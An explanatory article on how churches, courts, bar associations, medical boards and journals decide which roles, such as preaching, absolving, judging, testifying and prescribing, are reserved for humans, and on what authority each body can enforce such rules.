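# How Professional and Religious Bodies Decide Which Roles AI May Not Fill

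## Who can reserve a role for humans, and by what power

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, churches, courts, bar associations, medical boards and academic journals have written rules that reserve certain roles for humans, including preaching, absolving, judging, testifying, prescribing drugs and signing scientific papers. A reserved role is a position or act that one of these bodies allows only a human to hold or perform, even if that human uses artificial intelligence (AI) for help.

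Some professional and religious bodies can end a career over a breach, while others can only publish advice. Hardly any have direct authority over the companies that build AI systems.

### Tasks and roles

Most of the rules concern language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or part of a word. By repeating the prediction, they write sentences and whole documents. A chatbot is a program that uses a language model to hold a conversation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, defines both terms. It warns that a public chatbot generates a likely combination of words instead of taking its answers from an authoritative database, and that it may invent a case or a quotation.

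When an assistant, human or software, drafts a judgment and the judge reads, corrects and signs it, the assistant performs a task and the judge fills a role. The role is the standing to decide the case and to answer for the decision. The losing party can appeal against the signed judgment but not against the draft.

Under the English guidance, judges may use AI to summarise long texts, sort emails and compose memoranda. The judiciary advises them against using it for legal analysis, or for research they cannot check. They remain "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name" and must always read the underlying documents themselves. This duty to read matters because a judge who signed unread drafts would hold the office without deciding the cases.

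Some newer systems make it harder to distinguish doing a task from holding a role. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026) was a talk to regulators by a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards, who was giving his own views. He sorted medical AI by how far the human is from the decision. Administrative tools transcribe and schedule. Decision-support tools propose a plan that a clinician accepts or rejects. Autonomous tools order, adjust or renew something without a human reviewing each step. When software renews a prescription without a doctor's review, it is no longer obvious who holds the role.

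### Six kinds of power

A body that wants to keep a role human may hold one or more of six powers.

| Power | A body that holds it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' association | Nobody, until a state adopts the advice |
| To discipline | Grievance committees of New York's Appellate Division, a court | Lawyers practising in New York |
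| To license | Washington Medical Commission | Physicians licensed in Washington State |
| To ordain or authorise ministers | A Catholic diocesan bishop | Clergy ministering in his diocese |
| To refuse a manuscript | The editors of the journal *Science* | Authors who submit to *Science* |
| To refuse evidence | A US federal trial judge | The parties to that case |

Journal editors have the narrowest power, since a rejected author can send the paper elsewhere. A trial judge's ruling to exclude evidence is final for most purposes but applies to only one lawsuit. A licensing board or a bishop can do lasting damage. A physician cannot lawfully practise without a licence, and a priest loses much of his ministry if his bishop withdraws his permission to preach or hear confessions.

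Some of the power to reserve a role for humans comes from self-governance, meaning rules that a profession or religious body makes for its own members, and some comes from statute. Medical boards fall between the two. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), every US state and territory has a Medical Practice Act, which gives a board authority to enforce it. The Washington State Legislature used its power to protect public health to create that state's commission, which disciplines licensed physicians. Board members may be doctors, but their authority comes from the legislature and is limited to what the statute grants.

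A body's name is a poor guide to which power it holds. The Federation of State Medical Boards does not license or discipline anyone, as Sherman told his audience, although its name suggests that it sits at the top of the medical hierarchy. It represents 69 boards, verifies credentials and helps run the national licensing examination. *Advancing Medical Regulation* (Chaudhry, 2026), the Federation president's account of its year, describes the same kind of work: guidance for member boards, conferences, and AI tools for sorting complaints. When the Federation adopted a policy on AI in April 2024, it created no new duty for physicians, because only a board or a legislature could do that.

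Bar organizations with similar names can have different powers. In July, the New York State Bar Association (2026) reminded the public that it is a voluntary association that neither licenses nor disciplines lawyers, and that complaints should go to the court's committees. The State Bar of California is a public body that every practising California lawyer must belong to, and it handles licensing and discipline under the state's supreme court.

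The American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind no one and serve as a pattern for states to copy, according to Gonzaga University's library guide *Legal Ethics Research*. The ABA's opinions interpreting those rules are not binding either. *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, in Business Law Today, calls Formal Opinion 512, the July 2024 opinion on generative AI, useful but not binding on lawyers. An ABA opinion becomes an obligation only if a state adopts conduct rules, usually modelled on the ABA's, and its own authorities then read those rules as the ABA did. A lawyer who ignores that reading risks discipline. Even a state's own ethics opinions may be advisory, persuasive or binding depending on the state, according to Hofstra University's research guide. In a 1983 opinion, the State Bar of California concluded that the ABA's older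 code had no direct effect on lawyers in the state's courts, though a court might consult it where California law was silent. The State Bar committee described its own opinion as advisory too.

In the Catholic Church, a bishops' conference, the standing assembly of a country's bishops, does not outrank a single bishop for most purposes. Under canon 455 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, a conference can issue a binding general decree only where universal church law provides for it or the Apostolic See (the pope and his offices) has given a special mandate. The decree then needs a two-thirds vote of the bishops entitled to vote, review by the Apostolic See, and formal publication. Outside those cases, each diocesan bishop keeps his full authority, and the conference's president cannot speak in the name of all the bishops unless they all consent. So a conference that wanted a national ban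 on AI-written homilies would need a basis in universal law or a mandate from Rome. Without either, the ban would bind priests only in dioceses whose own bishops imposed it.

### Why a chatbot company is out of reach

All six powers depend on a relationship that a person enters by being licensed or ordained, submitting a manuscript, or appearing in court. A company that builds a chatbot has usually entered no such relationship, so a medical board, for example, has no licence to suspend. A court can bind a company that someone sues, but it does so under the general law, not under the court's rules about who may judge.

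Sherman told boards that when a tool acts inside a professional's practice, their authority reaches the professional, and "[w]hether it reaches the tool is a statutory question." In Utah, for instance, the state's AI office, not its medical board, authorised a trial of AI prescription renewals.

Boards have tried to reach outsiders before, and one attempt went to the US Supreme Court. Dentists in North Carolina complained to the state's dental board that people who were not dentists were whitening teeth for less money. State law did not list teeth whitening as dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the competitors stopped offering the service. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, challenged the board. The FTC's summary of *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*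 records a finding that the exclusion harmed competition and had no legitimate justification. *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) then held, over three dissents, that the board could not claim states' immunity from antitrust law. Practising dentists held six of its eight seats, and a board controlled by people active in the market has immunity only if the state actively supervises it, meaning that someone outside the market reviews the substance of its decisions and can veto them.

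A medical board controlled by practising physicians would face the same test if it told a chatbot company to leave the state. It might pass, because diagnosing and prescribing are much more central to a licensing statute than teeth whitening is. But it would need clear state policy and real state supervision, so the profession would not be making the decision alone.

That leaves four indirect routes.

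A body can tell its members how they may use a tool and hold them responsible for the result. In August 2026 the Washington Medical Commission was considering a draft policy that would hold physicians fully responsible for harm from an AI tool, even one their employer required them to use. The American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' association that could only comment on the draft, objected. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) reports that its chief executive, John Whyte, argued that such a physician has an incentive to "use AI tools as little as possible, or not at all". Whyte meant this as a criticism, but it also describes how a rule for doctors could affect a developer, through lost customers. His claim was a forecast, and the AMA offered no measurement of the effect.

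**Legislation.** A profession can ask lawmakers for a rule that binds everyone. Hundreds of members of the Washington State Nurses Association signed in support of a 2026 bill, HB 2155, that reserves titles such as "registered nurse" for licensed humans. The Washington Nurse's *Sorry AI, you can’t call yourself a nurse* (2026) reports that the bill stops chatbots, hospital robots and automated triage tools from presenting themselves as nurses. Lawmakers can also relax rules for AI. By June 2026, according to Sherman, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted regulatory sandboxes for healthcare AI, which waive certain rules for a limited time so that companies can test products under supervision, and seven more states had bills pending.

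Someone who has suffered a loss can sue an AI developer for unauthorised practice, meaning work the law reserves to licence holders. The insurer Nippon (2026) did so in a federal court in Illinois, and also claimed interference with a contract and abuse of process. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a dispute with the company and then tried to reopen the case with ChatGPT's help. She filed 21 motions, according to the complaint as reported in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. In May OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that the insurer's quarrel was with people who misuse the chatbot, as summarised in Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The dispute is over whether a company whose product writes legal arguments for a customer is practising law or selling a tool. A private insurer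 was able to bring that question to court without a bar association having to act.

AI developers can reserve roles for humans in their contracts with users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid anyone to build or offer a tool that gives other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid implying that the AI holds professional credentials, and automating high-stakes legal or medical actions without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more exact about when review must happen. If a business uses Anthropic's models to give individuals legal or medical advice, a qualified person must review the advice before it reaches them and have authority to change it. The reviewer must hold a licence if the law requires one. The business must also tell recipients that AI was involved.

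These terms help some professions more than others. OpenAI's list of sensitive areas includes law, medicine, insurance and migration but not worship or pastoral care, so a church can cite little in it to support reserving those roles for humans. The companies also have their own reasons for the wording, which Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes as a way to shift responsibility onto users.

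### Reasons, effects and the limits of documents

The bodies defend their rules with three main reasons:

- Inspiration is the claim that an act depends on divine guidance received by a person.
- Authenticity is the claim that words or care count only if they come from the person who appears to give them.
- Accountability is the claim that whoever acts must be able to answer for the act and bear sanctions.

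Critics suspect that professional bodies also want to protect their members' incomes, and the dental case shows why that suspicion is reasonable. After dentists complained about competitors' prices, the board warned those competitors that they might be committing a crime. The Supreme Court pointed to a structural risk that officials who work in the market they regulate will confuse their own interests with the public's, but it did not accuse the board's officials of bad faith.

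A reserved role makes a practical difference only if it affects deployment, the use of an AI system with real patients, litigants, worshippers or readers. A rule affects deployment when it leads someone to withhold, alter, supervise or withdraw a product. A company might decline to launch in a state, or stop its chatbot from drafting court filings. A clinic might have a physician check each AI prescription before it goes out, and a church might take down a chatbot it had offered to parishioners. A doctor who privately stops using a chatbot has followed a rule without changing how the product is deployed.

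The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply. Companies also drop products over cost, bad publicity or poor performance, so a withdrawal that follows a rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it. A company's own explanation would be better evidence, as would a product that behaves differently where the rule applies. The teeth-whitening letters, whatever their merits, are a clear case of the effect, since 47 of them were sent and the sellers left the market.

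The text of a rule establishes what a body says, when, to whom and for what stated reasons, but not what happens in practice. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI barred the use of its services for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional, and some readers thought ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. OpenAI had changed the contract but not the product, and the law firm Baker Donelson told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would keep working the same way.

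Published documents can also leave out how people did their work. Under their guidance, English judges generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so the past year's judgments give very little information about how many judges used a chatbot or whether they read the underlying papers. Medical boards leave fuller records, but these need careful reading. Sherman presented a review of public minutes from 63 US boards, in which 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023, and most were still only learning about the subject.

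## Written rules on preaching, sacraments and pastoral care

Since January 2025, the Catholic Church and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (often called the Mormon church) have published texts on AI in worship and pastoral care. Both accept AI for some of the work that goes into a sermon, but they set different limits. For confession and the Eucharist, the rite in which Catholics believe that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, the Catholic Church already had a rule that excludes machines, however well they perform.

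### Who has to follow the rules

The Latter-day Saint rule is section 38.8.47 of the General Handbook, the church's policy manual. Church leaders published it on 16 December 2025 and announced it in *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Latter-day Saint congregations have no paid clergy, and ordinary members take turns giving talks at Sunday worship and teaching lessons, so a rule on preaching has to cover all of them. LDS365, a website that follows church news, reprinted the full text. Almost every instruction in it is a "should", and it sets no penalty for ignoring one.

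The church is stricter with speakers at General Conference, the twice-yearly worldwide meeting at which its senior leaders preach, and asks them not to use AI for "initial drafts or final versions of their messages" (Deseret News, 2025). Gerrit W. Gong, one of the church's Twelve Apostles, described this request in Salt Lake City on 5 November 2025, about six weeks before the Handbook changed. He set no such limit for ordinary members.

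The Catholic texts differ considerably in authority. The earliest is the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence written by two of the pope's departments and approved by Pope Francis. Its main audience is the people who pass on the faith: parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. According to the essay *AI and the Vatican*, it was not meant to correct errors of doctrine or practice, unlike many notes from the same office. It has chapters on healthcare, education, warfare and humanity's relationship with God, but none on preaching or the sacraments.

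Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) has more authority than the earlier note. Catholic Outlook's commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, describes the change as a leap from a departmental document to papal social teaching. In the paragraphs that apply Catholic social teaching to digital technology, Leo focuses on power. He argues that a few companies now set the conditions of everyday life, and that local communities, including religious institutions, should have a voice in decisions about data and algorithms. He does not discuss who may preach or absolve in those paragraphs. Bishops have drawn principles from the encyclical and written the practical rules themselves.

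Leo made his most direct remark on preaching in a dialogue with the priests of Rome on 19 February 2026. Mares (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*, reports that the dialogue took place behind closed doors. The Vatican later released his words. As bishop of Rome, Leo could have made a binding rule for these priests, but he chose to "invite" them to resist the temptation to use AI to write homilies.

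The Diözese Gurk (2026), the Catholic diocese of Carinthia in southern Austria, went further and published a guideline in its official gazette. The guideline has bound all paid staff and volunteers in their church work since 15 June 2026. The diocese calls it open and provisional. It requires staff who use AI to complete training and bans any tool not on the diocese's approved list, but it sets out no penalties.

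In November the Austrian Bishops' Conference adopted a framework for the whole country. According to the conference's *Presseerklärungen zur Sommervollversammlung der Österreichischen Bischofskonferenz* (2026), a working group under Hermann Glettler, the bishop of Innsbruck, had been studying the legal and ethical questions for a year. The bishops' statement, which the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress printed in *Pfarrgemeinderatswahlen, KI-Regeln, Lebensschutz, Familien, Klimaschutz, Personalia*, gives the core clause word for word. The framework takes effect when the conference prints it in its next gazette. Every diocese must then appoint a person responsible for AI, who will join a national working group with specialists in data protection, information technology and theological ethics.

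The statement mentions neither a basis in universal church law nor a mandate from Rome. If the framework has neither, its force will depend on the individual bishops.

### Writing the sermon

In their clause on talks, Latter-day Saint leaders tell members that AI cannot replace the "individual work and spiritual guidance" that a divinely inspired talk, lesson, prayer or blessing requires. They also describe AI as helpful for research, editing, translation "and similar tasks", but do not mention drafting.

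The first half is also a claim about what AI cannot do, which is weaker than a ban. If a member has a chatbot write a talk and reads it out on Sunday, it would be hard to name an explicit rule the member has broken, unless the talk misled people. But by the church's account, the member has not prepared an inspired talk.

That account depends on the idea of inspiration. According to the Handbook, members invite the Holy Ghost to inspire their minds and hearts by studying the scriptures and the words of living prophets, and by praying. They can then teach by the power of the Spirit "through personal effort and the gift of revelation". Church leaders keep pairing effort with inspiration because inspiration depends on effort coming first.

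This may explain which tasks are permitted. Research supplies material before the speaker has decided what to say, while editing and translation change words the speaker has already chosen. A first draft comes in between, when the speaker is supposed to be seeking guidance. The Handbook doesn't give this explanation, but it fits the request to General Conference speakers, since the first draft is one of the two things they are asked not to hand over to AI.

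Gong also justified the conference request by saying that people who attend should be able to have confidence that all the messages are divinely inspired. Listeners cannot tell from a text whether the speaker prayed over it, so a known rule gives them some assurance. This is partly an argument from authenticity, because it concerns what the audience believes about where the words came from.

For ordinary members he gave a different reason, the speaker's own good, saying that members "will not grow spiritually" if they let AI write the talks they give at Sunday worship. David A. Bednar, another apostle, had made much the same point to students at Brigham Young University in January 2024, warning them that there are no spiritual shortcuts. By this reasoning, an AI-written talk deprives the speaker of that growth but may still do the congregation good, whereas under the argument from inspiration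 the congregation loses something too.

Leo XIV (2026), in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, also began with the preacher's own good. He told the priests that intelligence needs exercise, just as muscles die if people do not use them. He had made a similar case a month earlier in his message for the World Day of Communications, an annual papal message on the media. According to Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026), he accepted that AI can help with communication tasks but warned that people who stop thinking for themselves will lose their skills. He also wanted clear labels on anything that AI has generated or manipulated. That message was about the media in general, and its demands were addressed to companies, governments and educators more than to preachers.

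He also told the priests that, most importantly, a true homily (the sermon a priest or deacon gives at Mass) shares the preacher's faith, and that AI "will never be able to share the faith". He said parishioners want to see their priest's own experience of having known and loved Christ.

Leo's argument rests almost entirely on authenticity. He treats the homily as testimony, which needs a witness, and does not claim that God supplies its words, as a Latter-day Saint might of a talk. On this view, a chatbot's paragraph about loving Christ would be worthless as testimony because nobody had lived it, even if no parishioner could tell it from the priest's. Critics can answer that priests have long borrowed from printed collections of homilies.

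Taken literally, Leo's invitation is also wider than the Latter-day Saint request. He asked priests not to "prepare" homilies with AI, and preparation includes looking things up. The Austrian rules leave more room than that:

- In Gurk, staff may use approved tools for research, brainstorming and outlines. They may also have AI write, improve and translate "neutral" texts, and the diocese's examples are event notices, templates and checklists.
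- Under the national framework, AI may be used in preaching as long as its use is purely supportive.

The diocese of Gurk's guideline does not mention sermons. A sermon is hardly a neutral text like a checklist, so the natural reading is that a priest in Carinthia may ask AI for an outline but not for the sermon itself. But the diocese also writes that the basic pastoral mission may on no account give way to AI, which may at most support it *administratively*. This suggests a stricter answer, because outlining a sermon is not administration. A priest who wanted to know what is allowed would have to ask. The diocese calls the guideline provisional, which suggests that it expects to revise it.

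A priest in Gurk who did use AI for part of a sermon would have to check the output for invented facts and bias. He could not copy long passages word for word, because they might reproduce someone else's protected work. The diocese strongly advises a label such as "supported by AI" on any AI-written text published unchanged. The European Union's AI Act requires a label on images, sound and video that AI has generated or heavily manipulated. The diocese adds that a human being always has final responsibility for all content. The reason here is accountability, which would apply equally to a parish newsletter.

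The framework's word "supportive" is harder to apply. Someone could call a chatbot's full draft supportive if the priest then read, corrected and delivered it, much as a judge signs a judgment that an assistant drafted. The bishops say that AI should strengthen people in their responsibility, not replace them, and that its use needs critical review and human control. That suggests the test is who is in charge of the result. Leo's test is whether the faith in the homily is the priest's own, and a priest who corrected a chatbot's draft could meet the bishops' test without meeting Leo's.

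### Delivering it

Canon 767 of the Catholic *Code of Canon Law* does not mention AI, but it reserves the homily, as part of the liturgy, to priests and deacons. Even a learned lay theologian may not give one at Mass, so an AI may not either. The canon does not cover who writes the text, which is why Pope Leo had to appeal to his priests' conscience.

Latter-day Saints do not restrict preaching to ordained people in a comparable way, but their leaders have addressed machine delivery directly. Gong said that the church will not clone its leaders' voices. It generally avoids other AI-generated voices and images, although departments can request exceptions, which are always labeled. It does not use AI-generated images of Heavenly Father and Jesus Christ at all. In *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the church promises that people who interact with it will understand when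 they are dealing with AI, and that it will credit AI where readers might otherwise mistake who wrote something. These commitments cover the church's own conduct, so they affect how AI is deployed more directly than advice to members does.

By contrast, Kodaiji, a Zen Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced an android preacher called Mindar in 2019. Mindar takes the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, and preaches to visitors on the Heart Sutra, a short and much-recited scripture. People wrote the sermon, which is the part Latter-day Saints worry most about losing, but the android delivers it, a role Catholic law reserves for clergy. Tensho Goto, the temple's chief steward, defended the android by saying that Buddhism means following the Buddha's path, not believing in a god, and that the teacher's form matters little. A tradition that does not think a preacher needs ordination or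 revelation has less reason to object to a robot. Kodaiji's choice does not bind other temples.

### Why a machine cannot absolve

Under Catholic canon law, only a priest can absolve sins in confession (canon 965), and only a validly ordained priest can consecrate the Eucharist (canon 900). A machine cannot become a priest, because only a baptised man can be ordained (canon 1024) and only a human being can be baptised (canon 864).

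In canon law, an illicit act breaks the rules but still takes effect, while an invalid act has no effect. A Mass remains valid if the priest reads out a homily that a chatbot wrote. But if a chatbot tells a penitent that God has forgiven their sins, the Church holds that no absolution has occurred.

This rests on the teaching that Christ is the real minister of every sacrament and that ordination gives the priest the power to act in his person. The sacrament's validity therefore does not depend on how holy, attentive or eloquent the priest is. A bored priest who privately doubts his vocation still absolves validly, provided he says the essential words and intends to do what the Church does. The Church reached this position in ancient disputes over whether sacraments from unworthy clergy were valid. The position protects the faithful, who cannot know the state of a priest's soul.

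The Catholic rule on confession is very different from Leo's advice on homilies. His argument about homilies depends on what the priest personally brings, while the rule on absolution holds even if he brings almost nothing. That rule is based on office, a power that a person receives through a rite and that skill cannot replace, rather than on inspiration or authenticity. An experiment in which penitents preferred a chatbot's counsel would be relevant to how priests should listen, but it could not show that the chatbot had absolved anyone.

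Other parts of the law on confession do involve accountability. A priest normally needs his bishop's permission, called a faculty, to hear confessions. In danger of death any priest may absolve without one, so the Church relaxes this supervision in an emergency but never the requirement of ordination. A confessor who directly reveals a penitent's confession incurs automatic excommunication, and anyone who attempts to absolve without the power to do so also incurs an automatic penalty. These penalties apply to human offenders, and they do not clearly cover a person who builds an AI confessor without claiming to absolve anybody personally.

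Baptism does not always require a priest. In an emergency, anyone with the right intention can baptise, including a person who is not a Christian. Lack of ordination therefore cannot explain why a robot that poured water and spoke the words would not baptise. The reason is that no human being would be performing the act with the intention to baptise.

When the German bishops met in Fulda in September 2026, Cardinal Reinhard Marx of Munich said that sacraments happen only between one human being and another, "and never between human and machine", according to Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe schließen KI-Beichte aus*. The bishops were restating existing law, so his remark changed nothing for priests. The Austrian framework also covers the sacraments but allows supportive uses of AI in them. It is not obvious what those would be, though a translation on a screen during Mass would probably qualify.

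In Jewish law, the reason for requiring a person is based on obligation, not ordination. Under a rule in the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, someone who is not subject to an obligation cannot fulfil it on behalf of others. A prayer leader can fulfil the congregation's duty because he or she shares it. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodox and Reform in practice, approved a legal opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines, which concluded that a robot could not perform a commandment on a Jew's behalf. This argument does not apply to sermons, because a sermon does not fulfil anybody's obligation.

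### Advice and comfort

The reserved role is much harder to define when someone brings a minister a problem, because usually no rite is involved. The Latter-day Saint Handbook gives one fairly firm instruction, that leaders "should not rely upon AI" to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters. It refers members who need more than spiritual guidance to competent professionals. The Church is as concerned here about amateur advice as about AI, since a congregation's leader is usually a volunteer with another job.

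The Handbook states more broadly that interactions with AI cannot substitute for meaningful relationships with God and others. The model is Jesus, who listened to people, understood their needs and ministered to them. Gong put this in more theological terms, saying that AI systems "do not love, bless or relate to us by divine covenant", a covenant being a binding promise between God and a person. He also said that the church will avoid describing AI in words that suggest emotions, judgment, moral agency or spiritual capacity. This rule applies at the point where a lonely person might begin to treat a chatbot as a pastor.

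Catholic documents rest on a similar view of relationships. *Antiqua et nova* distinguishes the ability to perform tasks from the ability to think. LaPresse's *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025) quotes the note's list of things AI cannot replicate, which includes moral discernment and "the capacity to establish authentic relationships". *Antiqua et nova* argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including body and emotions, whereas intelligence in machines means only performing functions. It adds that this would be true even of a future system that seemed truly intelligent. Better chatbots therefore could not refute the argument, which also makes it hard to test.

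The Austrian bishops turned this view into a prohibition. They call "replacing" personal ties, talks with a pastor, community life or rites with AI "inadmissible" and "expressly rejected", according to the English translation in Catholic World Report's *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church* (2026). This is the firmest sentence in any of the Catholic texts on pastoral care, but its scope depends on what counts as "replacing".

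A parish with one priest for five villages might offer a chatbot that answers questions from bereaved families at night, when nobody is on call, while the priest still visits them in the morning. The parish could say that the chatbot supports pastoral care, because the families would otherwise have had nobody to talk to at that hour. If the priest then stops visiting because the families seem content, the same software has replaced him. A diocese would therefore have to find out what had happened to the visits, because inspecting the software would not show this. The new diocesan AI officers are the obvious people to ask. The clause makes no exception for families who might prefer the chatbot.

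Data protection rules may prevent more of these uses than theological ones do. The Diocese of Gurk bars staff from entering personal data into general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies usually process the data on servers outside the EU and often train their models on it. The banned categories include names, health, sex life and religious belief, so a pastoral worker could hardly describe a troubled parishioner to a chatbot without breaking the rule. Latter-day Saint leaders likewise tell members to keep church records, personal data and confidential communications out of AI tools that the church does not provide or manage. Neither rule stops parishioners from confiding in a chatbot themselves.

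The German bishops were less defensive about competition from AI. Marx suggested that the rise of AI could make the Church's strengths more visible, such as standing by people in need and comforting mourners. Heiner Wilmer, who chairs the German bishops' conference, said he expected AI to change religion but not to replace the Church.

Muslims can ask a mufti, a qualified jurist, for a fatwa, a reasoned but usually non-binding opinion on religious law. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist whose manuals scholars still use, required a mufti to be a learned, trustworthy Muslim who is legally responsible for his acts. Software might one day match the learning, but it cannot meet the requirement of legal responsibility because it is not accountable to God or a court. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, likewise holds that AI can assist a mufti but cannot replace him.

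Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, reach a similar conclusion about responsibility. Their public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019, before chatbots could write a passable sermon. The signatories deny that technology can be a moral agent and hold that God will judge only human beings for how they use it. None of the twelve articles is about preaching or counselling. Baptist congregations govern themselves, so even a more specific statement would leave the decision to each church.

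### The rules by act

In the table, "no specific rule" means that the texts discussed above do not deal with the act directly.

| Act | Latter-day Saints | Catholic Church | Other traditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a sermon | Members may use AI for research, editing and translation, but it cannot replace their own work and inspiration. General Conference speakers are asked not to draft with it. | The pope invites priests not to prepare homilies with AI. The Austrian framework allows supportive use. Gurk allows outlines but does not mention sermons. | Southern Baptist principles of 2019: no specific rule. |
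| Delivering it | The church will not clone its leaders' voices. | Only a priest or deacon may give the homily at Mass. | Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple, lets an android preach a sermon that people wrote. |
| Hearing confession | No specific rule on AI. Leaders should not rely on it for advice on sensitive matters. | Only a priest can absolve. Absolution by a machine would have no effect. | Jews and Muslims can confess to God without a minister. |
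| Counselling the bereaved | AI cannot substitute for meaningful relationships. | The Austrian framework bars AI from replacing pastoral conversations. Gurk allows administrative support at most. | Southern Baptist principles of 2019: no specific rule, but moral responsibility stays with humans. |

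## Written rules on judging and testifying

A court judgment, like a Catholic absolution, takes effect only if the person who gives it holds the right office. This requirement already kept AI from being a judge, so the officials who run courts have written mainly about how much of the work AI may do before a judge signs. Testimony has been harder to address. US courts already admit much computer output as evidence, and the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has spent three years on whether software may, in effect, give an expert opinion with no expert present.

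### What judges may hand over

The US federal judiciary gives its judges the most general advice. In July 2025 its Administrative Office issued interim guidance that lets judges and their staff use and experiment with AI. The task force that wrote it cautioned them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and urged extra care with novel legal questions. Users should check all output themselves, and they remain accountable for it. Individual courts can write stricter policies.

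The High Court of Kerala, which supervises the lower courts of a state in southern India, wrote a much stricter policy in the same month. District judges and their staff may use only tools that the High Court has approved. They may not use AI to reach findings, grant relief, or write an order or judgment under any circumstances, because the judge is fully responsible for a judgment. They must also record each use, and they can be disciplined for breaking the rules.

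Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, took a different view of drafting in Resolution 615 of March 2025. It lets judges have generative AI write supporting text for a judgment as long as they supervise it and complete the final version themselves. They may choose whether to mention this in the judgment, but they may not let the software decide a case on its own. Brazilian courts had about 80 million cases pending at the time, which probably helps explain the difference.

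| System | Research | Summarise | Draft | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Allowed, with checking | Allowed, with checking | Not ruled out | Judges cautioned against delegating it |
| England and Wales | Advised against unless the judge can check it | Allowed | Memoranda allowed, legal analysis advised against | Judge personally responsible |
| Kerala, district courts | Approved tools only, with citations checked | Approved tools only | Forbidden for findings, orders and judgments | Forbidden |
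| Brazil | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the judge supervises and finishes the text | Forbidden without the judge's review |

Accountability is the main reason for the rules in all four systems, and the English judiciary is also concerned about invented cases. But accountability doesn't explain why Kerala and Brazil disagree about drafts, because judges in both places are responsible for their judgments. The two seem to disagree about whether a judge who starts from a machine's draft is still deciding the case or mostly approving a decision already made.

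In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether ChatGPT had replaced a judge (judgment T-323). The judge, in Cartagena, had asked the chatbot in 2023 about an autistic child's right to therapy without fees, and included its answers in his ruling. The court found that it had not replaced him, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting it. A judge who consulted it first would have had a weaker defence. The court also told the judiciary's administrators to write guidelines.

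The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, has become more open to judges using AI. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the Council published its first guidelines in 2024 to raise awareness of AI's risks. The second edition, released on 20 October, encourages judges to use AI in support of the administration of justice, and an appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't have to disclose a law clerk's help. Courts, however, should be ready to explain how they evaluated, approved and secured their tools.

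In the 2024 edition, the Council held that a judge may not delegate the power to decide cases to a clerk or a computer program, however capable. Like the Catholic argument about absolution, this one rests on the office a person holds.

All of these texts are addressed to judges and court staff. The European Union's AI Act also binds the companies that build the tools. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments, are not classified as high-risk.

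No article of the Act forbids an AI judge. Its preamble states that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". A preamble guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The duties on developers were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

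### Why a witness has to be a person

A trial depends on witnesses describing events that the judge and jury did not see. The law has three ways to give witnesses a reason to be truthful or to expose them if they are not.

Rule 603 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires witnesses in US federal courts to swear or affirm that they will tell the truth before they testify. The oath or affirmation must be in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience".

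The other side's lawyer then cross-examines the witness, and can ask how far away they were standing, whether it was dark, who is paying them, and why they told the police something else. The jury watches the witness answer. In criminal cases the US Constitution gives the accused a right to confront the witnesses against them. Similarly, the rule against hearsay usually stops a witness from repeating in court what an absent person said, because nobody can cross-examine that person.

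Finally, a witness in a federal court who wilfully states under oath something they do not believe to be true commits perjury and can be imprisoned for up to five years.

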